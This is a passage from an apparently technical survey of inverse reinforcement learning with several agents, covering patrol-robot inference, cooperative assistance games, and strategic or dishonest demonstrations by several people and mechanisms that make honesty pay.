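| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

For the onion task, four pairs of people each sorted ten batches of ten onions. Across 2,304 states, the policies Dec-AIRL learned from these recordings produced 27 conflicts, such as both sorters reaching for the conveyor at once, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. A real robot then sorted onions with a person in five sessions. The team put 75% of the blemished onions in the bin with Dec-AIRL and 60% with MA-AIRL, while two people working together caught them all. Each session had only ten onions, so the difference between the two methods is about one missed onion per session.

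These results are good evidence that a robot's policy should depend only on what the robot can observe. They provide little evidence about whether the inferred reward was correct, because Sengadu Suresh and colleagues compared behaviour, not rewards. Partial views can also make a problem harder to solve, since an agent may need to remember earlier observations and work out what its partner has seen. Dec-AIRL avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that each agent can choose an action from its current local state alone.

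### Patrol robots that sometimes meet

*Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (Bogert and Doshi, 2014) uses a joint model only when the experts meet. The experts are two robots patrolling the corridors of a building. A third robot watches part of their route from a side room and has to predict their movements well enough to reach a goal without being seen.

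Each patroller has its own MDP, with a reward for things like moving along the corridor or turning around at a particular place. When the patrollers approach each other in a narrow corridor, they play a game with five actions each, such as stopping or sidestepping. The game has five equilibria that let them pass. In one, the first robot stops while the second goes around it.

If each patroller had 100 local states and five actions, two separate reward tables would have 1,000 entries in total. A joint table would have 10,000 states and 25 joint actions, or 250,000 entries for each robot. The game adds only 25 outcomes to the separate problems. Bogert and Doshi say that solving the separate problems is much faster, but they don't report running times.

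The method infers the patrollers' rewards in four steps:

1. It proposes a reward for each patroller and solves the two MDPs separately.
2. It simulates both patrols, replacing the usual policies with an equilibrium of the small game whenever the robots meet.
3. It compares the simulated visits to each visible state with the recorded ones.
4. It adjusts the rewards and repeats the process.

If a meeting happens out of sight, the watching robot can't observe which equilibrium the patrollers used. The method therefore simulates every equilibrium and gives each a weight proportional to $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the total difference between simulated and recorded visits. Two equilibria with differences of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, would get weights of 73% and 27%.

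In simulations of two buildings, this method predicted the patrollers' actions more accurately than a version that ignored their meetings. The simpler version became less accurate as more of the corridor came into view, probably because the observations included more sidesteps and stops that a lone robot's reward could not explain. After observing for about 350 seconds, the robot using the full method reached its goal about as often as one given the patrollers' true policies. With real robots and about 10% of the area visible, the full method's success rate rose to about 60%.

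Bogert and Doshi chose the payoffs in the small game, rather than inferring them, so that the equilibria would be sensible ways to pass. This works for robots in a corridor but would be harder to justify for people whose motives are unknown. The reduction in computation depends on meetings being rare and involving few robots. On a crowded road, where every driver is always reacting to somebody, the small games would merge into one large game.

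Treating the patrollers separately between meetings also assumes that they don't plan around each other. If one took a longer route to avoid a meeting, the method would probably infer a low reward for the corridor that the patroller avoided.

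## Models in which the learner is also a player

The robot in the patrol study watches from a side room and tries to stay unseen, so the patrollers have no reason to take it into account. But when a household robot learns from its owner, the owner knows it is there and may act differently as a result. Here a "two-player model" means a game between one expert and the machine that learns from that expert, not a game between two experts like those described earlier.

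### One reward, known only to the person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a game, also called an assistance game, between a person and a robot. Both receive the reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. If the person wants coffee, the robot's goal is for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

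The robot's later help depends on what it has learned, so the person can gain by teaching, and the robot can gain by asking or experimenting. Ordinary IRL excludes such behavior because it assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible. Someone making coffee efficiently would never stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is. The experts that Natarajan and colleagues studied also cooperate, but only with one another, while the learner watches.

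In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. When $\theta$ is below 0.5, making one of each pays if

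$$1+50\;>\;92\,(1-\theta)$$

which means that $\theta$ is above about 0.446. By symmetry, it also pays up to about 0.554. An observer who assumed that the person was ignoring the robot would conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

The same paper tested teaching on a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. One demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, while the other took a route designed to show the robot where the good places were. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL in both cases and did better with the teaching routes on every measure. Both demonstrators were computer programs, so the test does not show that people teach this way.

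### Expecting the person to teach

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building-block example to show that the robot can gain more if it expects the person to teach it. Two blocks are already stacked. Finishing a tall shape requires placing one of the last two blocks on top and the other at the side, while finishing a low shape requires placing both at the side. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

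Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 20% that the person wants the low shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the low shape has to do this, while someone who wants the tall shape could do either. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it therefore raises the probability of the low shape only to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.5\times0.8}=\frac13$$

and puts its own block on top. Whenever the starting probability is below a third, the person has no way to get the low shape. A robot that expects teaching reasons that anyone who wanted the tall shape would have made this clear by using the top, so a block at the side must mean the low shape.

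This robot does badly if the person isn't teaching. Someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot may put a block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the low shape. If people want the low shape 20% of the time, the pair builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes the person is ignoring it | 20% | 20% |
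| Robot expects teaching | 40% | 0% |

Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in any game with a shared reward, wrongly expecting a person to teach is at least as harmful as wrongly expecting them not to. The proof assumes that the robot responds optimally to the person it expects and that teaching does no harm. They also compared the two kinds of robot on routes that 60 people had taken through grids of safe tiles and tiles that carried a penalty. Some of these people knew that someone else would learn from their route. In both groups, the robot that expected no teaching identified the rewards more accurately than the one that expected teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant for the people who were teaching. Milli and Dragan attribute this result to people varying in how much they teach.

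Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching gives the person more control over the result, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. This argument is good when people have learned how the robot interprets them, but the 40% error rate makes expecting teaching a risky default for everyone else.

Another option is to base the robot's expectations on how people actually behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft alongside a simulated partner that had learned to imitate people. More than $10^{400}$ buildings were possible. With the assistant, the partner's average number of building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the building rose from 71% to 80%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant.

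Theoretical guarantees for these models are limited. With ten possible preferences and five actions each, a person and an assistant have about 30 billion pairs of deterministic policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms for repeated games whose average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. Their guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real users are unlikely to do.

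### Changing the person's situation

An expert's behaviour with a new partner can rule out rewards that fit the expert's behaviour with earlier partners. A learner that acts as the partner can create this evidence by changing its own policy. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner announces a policy at the start of each episode and the expert responds to it. The learner's policy determines the transition probabilities that the expert faces, so each episode adds a new set of linear inequalities that the same reward must satisfy.

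They prove that the learner has an ideal policy if it can create any transition probabilities and the person always responds optimally. The only non-constant rewards that fit the person's response to this policy are the true reward and versions of it with a different scale or an added constant. The ideal policy depends on the true reward, so the learner can use it to check a guess but can't know in advance which policy to choose. Few learners have this much control over their environment. For example, a robot may be able to open doors but can't rearrange the building.

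In one test, a simulated person steered a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards, whose positions the learner did not know. The learner could unlock two of the four doors around the cart at each step. After each episode, it picked a reward function that fitted all the person's responses so far and adopted the best policy for that function. Within a few episodes, it lost much less reward than a learner that had seen only the response to the initial policy. With a noisy simulated person, more recordings under the initial policy helped, but recordings under new policies helped much more.

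These results are good evidence that varying the person's situation helps the learner, but weaker evidence that deliberate probing does, because the learner in the noiseless test did not choose its policies to gain information. An observer who happened to see the same person in several mazes might learn just as much.

### When the learner has its own goals

A car approaching a crossing needs to work out where a pedestrian is going, but it also has its own destination. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, therefore let the learner's reward and the expert's reward differ in any way. Their method, BISIRL, repeats two steps:

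1. The learner interacts with the expert and adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward to make the expert's recorded behaviour more likely.
2. The learner adjusts the parameters behind its own policy to earn more of its own reward, taking into account how the estimate in step 1 would change.

Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds. The method therefore approaches a stationary point, but it may not find the expert's true reward.

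The table compares average returns in four simulated environments. The first column gives the returns of policies trained with both true rewards, and the last gives those of a method that assumes the learner and the expert share one reward.

| | True rewards known | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a target: learner | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 |
| Hiding a target: expert | −18.91 | −19.53 | −13.05 |
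| StarCraft: both | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 |
| Robot and pedestrian: learner | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 |
| Robot and pedestrian: expert | −12.98 | −13.16 | −38.09 |
| Computer security: learner | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 |

BISIRL came close to the first column in every case. Assuming a shared reward worked equally well in StarCraft, where the players do share one, but failed badly with the robot and the pedestrian. Mao and colleagues call the first column an upper bound, but it can't be one for the target game, because both players earned more when they were wrongly assumed to share a reward. Players with different goals can both do better away from equilibrium. The results therefore show that BISIRL reproduced the returns of equilibrium play, but not that it found the best possible policies or the correct rewards.

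An expert with different goals may also have a reason to mislead the learner. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a defender learns what a cyberattacker wants. An attacker who knew the defender was learning could pretend to want one target before attacking another, but the expert in BISIRL always acts on its true reward.

### Several people with a stake in the result

With several people, somebody may gain by misleading even a robot that is trying to help them all. The simplest approach is to learn from each person separately and then combine the results. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write it as

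$$\pi^R=\mathrm{RL}\Big(W\big(\mathrm{IRL}(\xi^1),\dots,\mathrm{IRL}(\xi^N)\big)\Big)$$

where $\xi^i$ contains person $i$'s demonstrations, $W$ is a rule for combining rewards, and RL finds the best policy for the combined reward. This treats the demonstrations as independent. But what the robot eventually does for one person depends on what it learns from the others, so each person has a reason to consider what the others will demonstrate.

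Suppose a robot sets the heating in a shared flat to the average of the temperatures that two flatmates choose while it is learning. A wants 18° and B wants 22°. If both are honest, the robot sets the heating to 20°. If B chooses 26° instead, the average is 22°, which is what B wants. A can exaggerate too, so each has a reason to outdo the other. If the thermostat runs from 10° to 30°, A ends up choosing 10° and B 30°, and the robot can no longer tell from their choices what either of them wants. A robot playing a separate assistance game with B would take B's choice as sincere, or even as helpful teaching.

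In a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that the same trick works on methods that match average features, such as maximum-entropy IRL. If $\phi_i^*$ is the list of features that person $i$ wants the robot's behaviour to have, the person should give a demonstration whose features are as close as possible to

$$N\phi_i^*-\sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j)$$

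where $\phi(\tau_j)$ is the list of features in person $j$'s demonstration. For B, this is $2\times22-18=26$. A computer can find the best demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty offers no protection. Misleading the robot doesn't always pay, however. In a simulated grid, the same person did best by being honest when the other person had similar preferences, and by misleading the robot when the other person wanted something different.

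A better averaging rule would not solve the problem in general, because of a theorem from voting theory. In 1973 Allan Gibbard studied procedures that involve no chance, have at least three possible outcomes and must work for any preferences. He proved that such a procedure can give everybody a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person dictates the outcome. Fickinger and colleagues treat demonstrations as votes and the robot's behaviour as the outcome, so the theorem applies whenever the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people giving them.

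### Making dishonesty costly

The proposed remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have real consequences for the demonstrator. B may not want to exaggerate if it means sitting in a room at 26° while the robot learns. Fickinger and colleagues call this a collegial mechanism. Person $i$ now maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb E\big[R_i(\tau_R)\big]$$

where $\tau_i$ is the demonstration, $\tau_R$ is what the robot does afterwards, and $\beta$ is the relative importance of the demonstration. Suppose that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. A dishonest demonstration then costs at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$, so honesty is best if $\beta>M$. For demonstrations with several steps, $M$ has to limit the total reward, not the reward at each step as their statement has it.

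A smaller penalty for dishonesty can also help. Suppose three people vote on three options, which are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the first voter. One of the others votes for the first voter's second choice, and the other votes for the third. If the first voter votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while voting for the second choice secures 0.4. If voters also receive the option they vote for, an honest vote is worth 0.83 and a dishonest one 0.8. The share of possible preferences for which a dishonest vote is sometimes worthwhile falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

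Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter messages in 2016. Pranksters got it to post racist comments within a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, a plausible but untested claim.

Strategic demonstration is probably a minor concern in recordings of ordinary traffic, because drivers bear the consequences of how they drive and rarely expect anyone to learn from it. It matters more when people can give false feedback without penalty, as when they compare pairs of chatbot answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest person can make the results of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that any method under which honesty is always the best strategy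 can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the highest possible average welfare for $k$ people, or 10% for ten people.

Their own method takes the median of people's inferred weights on each feature and leaves a small incentive to lie. If a third flatmate wants 20°, the median of 18°, 20° and 22° is 20°, and it stays at 20° even if B asks for 26° instead of 22°. The guarantee requires plenty of varied data and a robot that can adjust each feature independently of the others.

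### Inferring rewards and combining them

Even honest demonstrations may not show which option is best for the group. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it, so the robot never learns its value. Their proposed mechanism lets people choose repeatedly but carries out each option only the first time a person picks it, so each person reveals a full ranking. It then chooses partly at random, giving higher-ranked options a better chance. In this example, it would pick the middle option only about 30% of the time, because a ranking doesn't show whether a second choice is worth 0.4 or 0.1.

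Better inference could solve that problem, but it can't determine how to combine the rewards. Suppose option X is worth 1 to A and nothing to B, while option Y is worth 0.4 to each. X has the higher total, but Y gives the worse-off person more. Both comparisons use the same rewards, and nothing in A's or B's behaviour shows which one the robot should follow.

Adding people's rewards together also requires a common scale, which behaviour alone doesn't provide. If all of B's rewards were twice as large, Y would have the higher total, 1.2 against 1. Fickinger and colleagues set the scale in their voting examples by making each person's rewards add up to 1, which amounts to deciding how much weight each person gets.

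A joint model of all the experts estimates what each person wants, but it too leaves open how much each person should count. If the inferred rewards include altruism, adding them together counts some people's interests more than once.
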